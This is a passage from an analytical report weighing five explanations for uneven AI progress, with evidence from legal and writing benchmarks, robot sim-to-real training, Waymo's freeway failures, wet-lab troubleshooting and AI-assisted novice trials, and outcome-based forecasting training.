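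The check for serious errors changes the ranking. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model in Artificial Analysis's top 15, but made 1.68 serious errors per task and passed only 8.9% of tasks. Draft B for the tenant has the same fault. Artificial Analysis added the check after Harvey found that such errors strongly affect which work lawyers prefer.

The scores also do not follow general ability closely. Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the two leaders on Epoch AI's general capability index, but in Vals AI's ranking it is far behind Muse Ember, which passed 25.0% of tasks at 12 cents each. Some developers may have trained more for this kind of work, as the commercial-effort explanation suggests, or some models' work may suit the judges better. OpenAI's Astra for Law scores 5.8 points higher than the company's general model in the Artificial Analysis ranking, although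 better tools could account for part of the difference.

These benchmarks cannot yet show how fast models are improving. In Artificial Analysis's first version, Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%, but the tasks and scoring have changed. Harvey's tasks also mix checkable requirements with judgment. For example, a second lawyer can check whether a report on a company's contracts identifies every relevant clause. The report may also have to advise whether the risk is worth taking, and a second lawyer can dispute that advice but not verify it.

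*Judge AI* mentions an experiment in which law professors preferred a model's answers to students' contract law questions over other professors' answers. However, explaining settled law to a student is closer to applying a rule than to advising a client.

### More examples or better scores for writers

For creative writing, the most direct evidence is about data. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) compared passages by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with passages by writers who had a master's degree in creative writing (an MFA). The passages were up to 450 words long and written in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Twenty-eight readers with MFA training and a group of college-educated general readers judged them in pairs without knowing who had written them.

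When the models worked only from a prompt, the MFA-trained readers preferred the human writers. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on each author's books, training it further to imitate them. After that, both groups of readers preferred the AI passages, the general readers by a wider margin. No grader scored drafts during this training, so many examples were enough to change the experts' verdict, as the data-abundance explanation would predict.

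But the models had probably read a good deal by or about these authors during pretraining, and that had not been enough. AI detectors flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so fine-tuning may have helped mainly by removing the recognisable style of chat models. Much of that style probably comes from the training that follows pretraining. If so, pretraining had already given the models the ability, and later training had hidden it.

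To separate these possibilities, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on the author it will imitate and another on a different author of similar standing. If readers liked both copies' passages equally well, the benefit would come from losing the chat style. If the first copy did much better, the particular examples would matter.

The result is also limited in scope. Readers can compare an imitation with the original author's work, which gives them a clearer standard than whether a new story is good. A 450-word passage does not test whether a model can sustain a plot. General readers liked the AI passages more than trained readers did, so any forecast about readers must specify which group it covers.

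Together with the HealthBench experiment, this one suggests that the choice of test can determine which training method looks better. Imitating experts did much worse than rubric training when rubrics measured the result, while imitating authors did very well when blind readers judged it. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't show whether examples or scores teach writing better. Testing that would require training copies of one model each way, at equal cost, and having readers who never saw the rubrics judge the writing.

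### What to expect through 2028

The five explanations lead to different expectations for the two fields:

| Explanation | Legal judgment | Writing | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Applying rules improves quickly, advice under loose standards slowly | Improves where rubrics capture what readers value | Models match experts on advice without better graders |
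| Data abundance | Improves fastest where courts publish most | Improves fastest in genres with the most published text | Equal progress in confidential fields and heavily published ones |
| Tacit knowledge | Models stay closer to good students than to experienced lawyers | Little commitment, since books display much of the skill | A model trained only on published law advises as well as senior lawyers |
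| Task horizon | Short questions come before whole cases | Short pieces come before novels | Success does not depend on length |
| Commercial effort | Corporate law comes before work for clients who pay little | Business writing comes before poetry | Neglected fields improve just as fast |

The strongest evidence against the verifiability explanation would be models matching experienced lawyers on advice while lawyers still agreed only about two-thirds of the time and judge models were no more accurate than they are now. Researchers could test for such a match by having lawyers make 1,000 independent blind choices between a model's advice and a senior lawyer's, which would give a margin of error of about three percentage points. A result near 50% would mean that the lawyers could not tell which was better on average, but it would not show that either was right.

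Suppose instead that rubric scores keep rising until 2028 while blind readers see no improvement. Anyone who had forecast fast progress in writing because rubrics make it checkable would be wrong. A supporter of the checkability explanation could fairly blame inaccurate rubrics only if they had already forecast slow progress for that reason. The lawyers' J of 0.08 in *JudgmentBench* would have justified that forecast.

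The data-abundance explanation would be hard to defend if expert readers in 2028 still preferred human writers to the leading models in genres with millions of published examples, and fine-tuning on more examples no longer helped. Another test would be whether models do better in areas of law where courts have published thousands of opinions than in areas where the parties settle in private. Harvey's 120 private tasks include only five from each area, and a benchmark would need many more to make that comparison.

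## Robotics with and without good simulators

Checking whether a robot has dropped a glass is far easier than checking whether a legal argument is sound. But RL also needs many attempts, and each attempt on a real robot takes time, wears out parts and leaves a mess that someone has to clear up. A simulator avoids these problems by calculating how a virtual robot and its surroundings would move. It can reset instantly, run thousands of attempts at once and score them automatically, so simulated tasks meet all three of Karpathy's conditions for a task that a model can practise.

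Simulation can save a lot of time. The mathematics training described earlier took about 1.6 million attempts. At 20 seconds per attempt, one robot would need more than a year of nonstop work to make that many. A simulator running 2,048 virtual robots would finish in under five hours, even at real-time speed.

The verifiability explanation predicts fast progress where simulators are accurate, as for walking and flying, and slow progress where contact is hard to model, as with cloth, cables and many-fingered hands. Walking is a good test because two rival explanations predict slow progress there, the data-abundance explanation because there are few usable recordings and the tacit-knowledge explanation because walking is a bodily skill.

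### From the simulator to the machine

Training a robot to walk usually involves four steps:

1. Engineers build a virtual copy of the robot, including its joints, motors and weight.
2. The simulator runs thousands of copies and gives each a slightly different weight, motor strength and floor friction. This is called domain randomisation.
3. RL trains a policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The reward might be for walking at a set speed without falling.
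4. Engineers load the policy onto the real robot, often without any further training.

Randomisation keeps the policy from relying on exact values that the simulator may have wrong. If the variations are wide enough, the real robot behaves like one of them.

Training in simulation works well for walking. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports that one controller completed its tasks on all seven humanoid models tested. Every robot kept to a set speed less accurately than its simulated copy, and the difference was greater for full-size robots, which have higher gear ratios and looser joints. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it also worked on real robots.

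Randomisation can still miss something important. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), policies trained with randomisation walked on uneven and slippery laboratory floors, but all of them fell on a gym mat six centimetres thick. Policies trained with disturbances to the forces in the robot's joints all crossed the mat.

A simulator is a kind of verifier, and RL can exploit its errors. *AGILE* (2026), which presents a system for training humanoids, reports that some policies learned movements that real motors could not follow. *FetchMan* (2026) trained a humanoid in simulation to walk to an object and grasp it. With one vision component, the policy succeeded 42% of the time in the simulator and never on the real robot. With a better component, it succeeded 67% of the time in the simulator, and the final system succeeded in 73.3%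 of real trials, in rooms it had not seen.

### Handling objects

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) agrees that simulation works for robots that walk, fly or do backflips, but considers it very unreliable for handling objects. Grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction between microscopically uneven surfaces, which are hard to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

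Results from 2026 partly support him. *AffordSim* (2026) trained five kinds of policy entirely in simulation and tested them on a real robot arm. The best policy succeeded in 10 of 40 trials. It put a banana on a plate in 4 of 10 trials but hung a mug on a rack in only 1 of 10.

Other systems did much better. *SUGAR* (2026) used videos of people and then trained in simulation. A real humanoid succeeded in 46 of 60 trials across six tasks, such as carrying a box and picking up a bottle. But a motion-capture system tracked the scene, so the trials were an easier test of vision than *FetchMan*'s. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model wrote the control programs, and the best succeeded in 93.3% of real trials on one task and 66.7% on another. Some of the other programs did worse on the robot than in the simulator, mainly because contact and movement differed between the two. These results suggest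 that simulation is already good enough for carrying and simple grasping, but not for tasks that need precise contact.

Simulators can also produce demonstrations. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid trained on 100 simulated demonstrations succeeded 43.3% of the time, nearly as often as one trained on 100 real demonstrations (46.7%). The researchers then made 800 simulated demonstrations with more varied starting positions, table locations and objects. In real-world tests that varied the same things, the robot trained on simulated demonstrations succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the one trained on real demonstrations.

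The result shows that a shortage of human records need not hold up progress if a simulator can replace them, which counts against the data-abundance explanation. It doesn't show that a simulated demonstration is better than a real one, because the larger set was eight times the size and more varied.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg uses "data gap" to mean the difference between the amount of data available for training language models and the amount available for training robots. He cites an estimate by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view a large vision-language model's training data. Robots need training video paired with a record of the robot's movements. The largest such dataset Goldberg knew of in August 2025 held about one year's worth.

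Most of this data came from teleoperation, in which a person remotely guides the robot through every movement of a task, often hundreds of times. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot yet recover precise finger movements from it. Goldberg therefore recommends putting robots to work on narrow jobs and learning from the data they record. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose package-sorting machines have collected 22 years of data in four years. Conventional engineering makes the machines reliable enough to sell, and people help when a machine drops a package. In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (2026), Goldberg still considers the shortage of data the main obstacle.

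Companies have since collected far more data. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours in November 2025 and said that robotics was "no longer limited by data". By April 2026 Generalist had half a million hours. According to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, people produce much of this data by doing manual work while wearing pincers that record their movements.

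How soon this could close the gap depends on the growth rate. If Generalist keeps adding 230,000 hours of data every five months, it will need about 1,600 years to collect 100,000 years' worth. If its dataset instead keeps growing by the same percentage, doubling every 5.6 months, it will reach about 3,000 years' worth by the end of 2028 and pass 100,000 in 2031. Two data points are too few to tell which is more likely, and nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models do.

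Generalist also reports a scaling law, in which the error in predicting a robot's next action falls steadily as the dataset grows. As with loss in language models, this trend does not show which tasks a robot will be able to do. Generalist says its newer model, GEN-1, needs only about an hour of robot data for each new task, but acknowledges that the model cannot solve every task. The Robot Report says the headline 99% success rate is too low for some jobs. At that rate, a robot that packs 1,000 boxes a day would fail on ten of them.

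### Skill that depends on touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that collecting more video of people at work will not make robots dexterous. Tesla and Figure plan to train their humanoid robots on such video, but it leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick up a match and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could see just as well.

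Brooks also argues from history. Speech recognition, image recognition and language models all learned from data that engineers had prepared in a suitable form, using methods people had developed to record and transmit sound, pictures and writing. No comparable method exists to record touch and play it back. Brooks's claim is stronger than Polanyi's, because the knowledge is missing from the recordings as well as from what people can say.

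In September 2025, Brooks forecast that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called making useful humanoids a "few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips for robotics and Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots. One of Brooks's readers objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is still far below what factory work requires.

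*Dexterous Point Policy* (2026) partly challenges his argument. The researchers trained a robot hand on human demonstrations, and it succeeded in 81.7% of attempts to pick up and place objects and 63.9% of attempts at harder tasks, including using tools. Two other methods trained on the same demonstrations scored below 5% on both. The difference must therefore come from the method rather than the number of demonstrations.

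A success rate of 64% is well short of profitable dexterity, so Brooks's forecast stands for now. Researchers could test his reasoning sooner by collecting 1,000 demonstrations of a delicate task with touch sensors and training two copies of a policy, one with the touch readings and one without. If both did equally well, touch would matter less than Brooks thinks. If only the copy with touch succeeded, that would strongly support the tacit-knowledge explanation.

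### Unfamiliar objects and rooms

A robot that has practised one task in one room may fail when something changes. The table compares success rates in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared 12 humanoid policies, and the second row shows the one that did best on new tasks. The third and fourth rows come from *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), in which a robot picked a carrot off a moving conveyor and put a shuttlecock on a plate.

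| Test | What changed | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dexterous Point Policy* | Objects of similar shape | 81.7% | 76.7% |
| *LocoManiLab*, leading policy | The task | 80.2% | 25.2% |
| Carrot and shuttlecock, before RL | Position or angle | 82% | 38% |
| Carrot and shuttlecock, after RL | Position or angle | 95% | 73% |

Robot policies perform about as well with a new object of a familiar shape, but much worse on a new task. New rooms are also hard for them, and no policy in *LocoManiLab* averaged more than 15.5% there.

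Reinforcement learning nearly doubled success in unfamiliar conditions in the carrot and shuttlecock tests. A model scored each attempt by estimating how likely it was to succeed, and the researchers kept updating that model during training. A verifier like this could let robots practise tasks that nobody can simulate accurately, although practice on real machines would still be slow.

Results for Physical Intelligence's π0.5 vary widely with the test. In *WLA³* (2026), which presents a rival model, π0.5 averaged about 66% on six real tasks with changed positions, lighting and backgrounds, after training on demonstrations of those tasks. It was also the policy that scored 25% in *AffordSim*, after training only on simulated data. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested π0.5 and several other policies without training them on its tasks, and no policy exceeded 30% on any task. Policies with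 quite different designs failed in similar ways, which suggests the cause lies in the tasks or in the data the policies share.

Comparing progress over time is difficult because, as *X2Real* (2026) points out, laboratories use different robots, rooms and procedures. A forecast for 2028 should therefore name one benchmark and specify whether the robot may train on that benchmark's tasks.

### Driverless cars

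Self-driving cars have had most of the advantages that robotic manipulation lacks. Developers can simulate traffic and record people driving. Yet Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020 and did not begin carrying passengers on California's freeways until November 2025.

Waymo's cars now have a strong safety record. Waymo reports that they drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million earlier miles.

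These rates partly explain why driving took so long. A car that drove 99% of miles safely would crash 10,000 times in a million miles, so the success rate in Generalist's headlines would be far too low for driving. None of the five explanations takes account of how reliable a system must be before anyone can use it. A fair comparison between driving and folding laundry would require the same reliability of both.

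Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, but its cars have recently failed on freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of them entered a construction closure near Burlingame, California, on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident, one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

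Waymo had already tried to fix the problem by pausing freeway rides in May after similar incidents and issuing a recall, and it gradually resumed the rides from late July. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp-closure signs. A software update meant to keep Waymo cars from passing stopped school buses may also have failed. Most of those cases came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

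The data-abundance explanation came closest to predicting these failures. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's driverless miles would amount to about 1,500 years of driving, 27 times as much as Generalist's dataset. But very little of that time would have involved a closed freeway lane, and models learn rare material poorly even when data is plentiful overall.

The tacit-knowledge explanation accounts for a different failure. Waymo issued a second recall in November after a car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, lost sight of the officer and had a collision. A human driver would probably have guessed what the officer wanted. This is similar to Collins's example of cycling in traffic. But a sign that closes a ramp is an explicit instruction, so tacit knowledge cannot explain why the cars drove past it.

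The other explanations fit less well. Verifiability gives no reason to expect closures to be especially hard, because a program can easily tell whether a virtual car has entered a closed lane. However, a simulator only helps with situations that someone has thought to include. The task-horizon explanation predicts that these decisions would be among the easiest, since they take a person seconds, though METR did find that the horizon of Tesla's driving software grew slowly. The commercial-effort explanation predicts faster progress than Waymo made, although driving might have taken even longer with less money.

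Waymo's next attempt to fix the freeway problem could separate the first two explanations. Suppose Waymo trains its software on thousands of simulated closures with varied signs, cones and lighting. The verifiability explanation predicts that this automatically scored practice will make up for the lack of real examples, so the cars will handle every kind of real closure, including layouts that no engineer simulated. If the cars handle the simulated layouts but still drive into closures with unfamiliar layouts, the result would favor the data-abundance explanation.

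## Laboratory troubleshooting

A failed experiment may not show until the next day, and even then there may be no sign of the cause, whereas anyone can see at once that a robot has dropped a glass. For example, a biologist who puts DNA into bacteria may find no colonies on the plate the next morning. The cells may have been dead, an enzyme may have stopped working, or the DNA may have been too dilute. If each repeat takes two days, testing six possible causes one at a time could take 12 days.

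Published protocols often leave out what experienced people know about such failures, as Collins found with the laser builders. Singhal, in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, gives the example of cells that die during a gene-editing experiment. A textbook explains how gene editing works but doesn't teach a newcomer to find out why the cells died.

The tacit-knowledge explanation therefore predicts that AI will lag at troubleshooting, but two of its rivals predict the same. One is that AI has few examples to learn from, because scientists rarely publish failed attempts. The other is that answers are hard to check, because each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative, as Zitnik (2026) argues in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT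 that found a lag at troubleshooting. To tell the three explanations apart, we need to know which part of the work AI fails at.

### Written tests

LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of biology tests, included questions about faulty protocols. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder successor to those questions, ProtocolQA2, which has 125 items. Experts planted an error in each protocol, such as a changed incubation temperature, that would clearly ruin the result. The model receives the protocol and the bad result and has to name the error without the multiple-choice options that the original questions provided. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) presents ProtoPilot, which scores slightly higher on ProtocolQA2 than the other systems in the paper's comparison.

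*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) has 149 tasks based on the differences between published protocols and the versions that scientists had adapted for their own experiments. An AI judge scores each answer with a rubric based on what the scientist changed.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has compared models with specialists on two tests of practical knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers everyday laboratory methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for another model, Beam, on the virology questions that need no images.

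| Test | AI system | Score | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text only | Beam | 52% | 21.1% |
| Virology, all questions | GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | All scored lower |
| Molecular biology | GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | All scored lower |
| ProtocolQA2 | ProtoPilot | 63.2% | No score |
| BenchBench-Protocol | Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | No score |

The specialists often answered only some of the questions, usually those in their own field, so their scores aren't exactly comparable with the models'. Still, the gap on the virology test is too wide to dismiss.

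We can't tell whether 60% is good or bad on the tests without specialists' scores. The pattern of mistakes is more informative. Sivakumar and colleagues found that models did fairly well at reasoning from results to conclusions, and worse when a task needed tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would think best. The tacit-knowledge explanation predicts this. But the finding comes from an informal reading of the failures, and the rubric rewards the change that one scientist made, although a different change might have worked as well.

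*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. They lacked a sense of which fact mattered, and laboratory records may seldom explain that.

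Models can also help with unpublished experiments. On a test that OpenAI built from proprietary laboratory data, GPT-5.5 scored 55.8% and the company's life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, scored 63.2%. At least some of what a scientist needs for unpublished work must therefore follow from published knowledge.

### Novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people do physical laboratory work. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks, which included measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells and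 assembling pieces of DNA. They had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from an inventory.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can swing such a result.

In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could make success about a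 quarter less likely or more than twice as likely.

Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups, but the AI group by much more.

A larger trial could measure the effect more precisely. If AI doubled the completion rate from 6% to 12%, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. METR puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 700 people would cost about $8.7 million. For comparison, METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million.

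### Why strong test scores did not help novices more

Hong and colleagues chose their models for high scores on written tests, including LAB-Bench's protocol questions, so the small benefit needs explaining. One possible explanation is that the models were still too weak. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them.

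| Stage of the DNA task | People remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 31 had used the wrong pieces or method, and 17 failed after choosing correctly. The original analysis made hand skill look like a much bigger obstacle because it counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, when many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

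Choosing the pieces means comparing sequences on a computer, so tacit knowledge can't explain errors at this step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The verifiability explanation would predict quick improvement at this step, because a program can check whether a set of pieces fits together.

Among the 29 people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. If all 60 who requested materials had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as actually did. This estimate is optimistic, because people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful in the lab.

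Poor questions from novices may also have contributed. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can give a model details a beginner wouldn't think to describe. But people who used AI more or uploaded more images did no better at growing cells. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse on low-quality prompts than 2026 models do, so this problem may shrink even if users don't change.

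Written tests also omit hand skill and observation. The 17 people who failed with a workable plan may have lacked both. A written question already describes what went wrong, so the person answering doesn't have to notice it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw results, because tests built on figures from published papers may miss the ambiguity of daily work. This test comes closer to measuring observation, but it still doesn't measure skill at handling cells.

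Finally, much of the supposedly tacit knowledge may have been recorded. SecureBio lists tacit knowledge among the things its virology test covers, but a question with an answer key can contain only know-how that somebody has put into words. In Collins's terms, this is relational tacit knowledge, and models seem to have learned a lot of it.

The trial supports the same conclusion. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded on their own. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Videos had apparently captured know-how that text leaves out, and the internet group could watch them too. The trial therefore measures what AI adds to the internet, so a small benefit doesn't show that the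 knowledge was unrecorded.

Good evidence supports both weak models and a lack of hand skill as explanations. A repeat of the DNA task could help tell them apart by giving a third group a specialist's complete written plan. If most of that group succeeded, bad advice would have been the main obstacle in 2025. If most still failed, better written advice would not help novices much.

### Systems that learn from real results

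An AI model can avoid some of these problems if it is given the results of its suggestions. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with the start-up Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard way of joining two pieces of DNA and putting them into harmless laboratory bacteria. Scientists tested the proposals and reported how many colonies grew, and the best results went into the next prompt. The final protocol produced 79 times as many correct clones as the original from the same amount of DNA.

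Most of the improvement came from a single round of suggestions rather than from repeated learning. Over five rounds and 44 reactions, GPT-5 made the joining step 2.6 times as efficient. One round of 13 suggestions made the second step 36 times as efficient, mainly by concentrating the bacteria before adding the DNA. Practitioners generally avoid handling these cells this way because they consider them fragile, but an inexpensive experiment showed that they were too cautious in this case.

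The experiment also shows how noise can mislead such a system. The scientists measured each proposal only once in the first screen, and many of the best-looking reactions did less well when retested. If 44 variants were all as good as the standard method, and single measurements typically varied by 30%, the best of the 44 would still appear about 66% better. OpenAI therefore based its final figures on three independent experiments.

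A robot then followed one of the improved protocols. The improvement over the standard method was nearly the same as when people did the work (2.13-fold against 2.39-fold), but the robot's plates had only about a tenth as many colonies. OpenAI suggests that the causes include imprecise liquid handling, poor temperature control and the subtleties of handling cells by hand. The tenfold gap roughly measures how much the written protocol leaves to the person following it. But the gap hardly affected the comparison between protocols, so an automated laboratory may be able to improve a method without matching a skilled technician.

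Later systems have automated more of the experimental loop. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how Ginkgo Bioworks' robots carried out GPT-5's experiments on making protein without living cells. The robots ran 36,000 reactions in six months with little human intervention, according to R&D World. SynBioBeta reports that the cost of materials fell from $698 to $422 per gram of protein. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes an AI system at Chalmers University of Technology that chooses questions about yeast, recommends experiments and interprets the results.

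*AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes the most relevant case for troubleshooting. Google's system found what appeared to be a better molecule for recognising the protein myoglobin, but control experiments showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better. People still review the plans and supervise the robots.

Apart from this case, these systems mostly improved methods that already worked, and each result was a number that could rise or fall. When a method fails completely, that number may stay at zero until the system finds the right change. The successes are therefore better evidence about optimisation than about troubleshooting.

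### What the explanations predict for automated laboratories

An automated laboratory acts as a verifier because it runs and scores experiments without people. The verifiability explanation therefore predicts that AI will improve quickly at the bench work that robots can do, starting with methods that give a result in a day or two. Even these experiments are far slower than checking mathematics. The mathematics training run described earlier used 1.6 million attempts, and running that many experiments at Ginkgo's pace would take more than 20 years. A hundred laboratories of the same size could do it in under three months.

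The tacit-knowledge explanation predicts that AI will tune reactions well but will still need people when something goes wrong that the instruments do not record. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories already in this position. If people have to step in as often in 2028 as they do today, despite many more automated experiments, this explanation will look stronger.

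The data-abundance explanation predicts that AI will improve fastest in laboratories with long archives of failures, even if other laboratories have equally good robots. Google's system, for example, saves video and a log of every action, including those in failed runs. The task-horizon explanation predicts that AI will first learn to find faults that take an expert an hour to find, and only later those that take a week, whether or not a robot does the work. The commercial-effort explanation predicts faster progress in drug discovery than in fields such as soil microbiology, even with the same equipment.

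A laboratory could test the first two explanations by planting 100 faults in routine DNA experiments. Half would come from published troubleshooting guides, and half would be faults that technicians recognise but nobody has written down. The AI could order up to ten further experiments before naming each cause. If it identified the causes of both kinds equally often, being able to check its guesses would have made up for the missing records. If it did well only on the published faults, checking guesses by experiment would not be enough to replace what technicians know.

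## Forecasting and medicine: answers that arrive late

A laboratory experiment usually produces a result within days. Election forecasts and treatments for heart disease also have clear outcomes, but these may take months or years to arrive, and luck affects them. A sensible forecaster can give an 80% chance to something that doesn't happen, and a patient can recover despite the wrong treatment.

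Because of this delay, the verifiability explanation's prediction depends on how strictly it is read. Quick checking is one of the conditions of verifier's law, so on a strict reading AI should improve slowly at both kinds of work. On a looser reading, developers don't need to wait, because archives already contain settled forecasting questions and records of patients whose later health is known. The data-abundance explanation relies on the same archives, at least where developers can access them. The forecasting archive is large. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about one million settled questions and contracts from four platforms.

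### Practising on the past

To train a model on past events, a developer hides an outcome that is already known:

1. The developer picks a settled question, such as whether a bill passed by June, and a date before anyone knew the answer.
2. A program gives the model the question and news published before that date.
3. The model makes several attempts, each ending in a probability.
4. The program scores each probability against what happened.
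5. RL adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well.

The usual measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question and a forecast probability p, it is:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A model that gives the bill an 80% chance of passing scores 0.04 if the bill passes and 0.64 if it fails.

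On average, this score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose bills of this kind pass 70% of the time. A forecast of 70% then averages 0.21, the best possible score (lower is better), and a forecast of 80% averages 0.22. But on any single bill, the 80% forecast has a 70% chance of scoring better, because it does so whenever the bill passes. It would take about 320 independent questions like this for the 70% forecaster's expected lead to match the usual 95% margin of error, whereas a contest problem can be graded immediately with an answer key.

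This kind of noise can also disrupt training. A common RL algorithm divides the rewards in each group of attempts by their spread. In the example, the 80% forecast gains 0.05 on the 70% forecast when the bill passes and loses 0.15 when it fails. If those are the only two attempts in the group, the division makes the gain and the loss the same size, and since the gain comes more often, the model drifts towards overconfidence. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it.

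### Few independent events

A million settled questions are worth much less than a million separate lessons, because one event can decide many of them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues give the example of the 2024 US presidential election, which affected the answers to a great many questions about 2025. A model that simply bets on the right winner will look brilliant on all of them. If n questions have an average correlation of r, then for judging average accuracy they are worth only:

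effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.01, 1,000 questions provide as much information as 91 independent ones, and 10,000 provide as much as 99, so adding more questions about the same months helps very little. Training has a similar problem, because a model might learn what followed from one election result but little about how to forecast the next one.

Developers can get more out of each event by having a model forecast it from more than one date. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 1,028 settled events, most of them at several dates before the outcome. It used a version of the Brier score that allows for several possible answers, runs from 0 to 2 and can't be compared with the scores above. Training with one date per event lowered the model's score from 0.731 to 0.668, and training with several dates lowered it to 0.626. The extra dates helped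 most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

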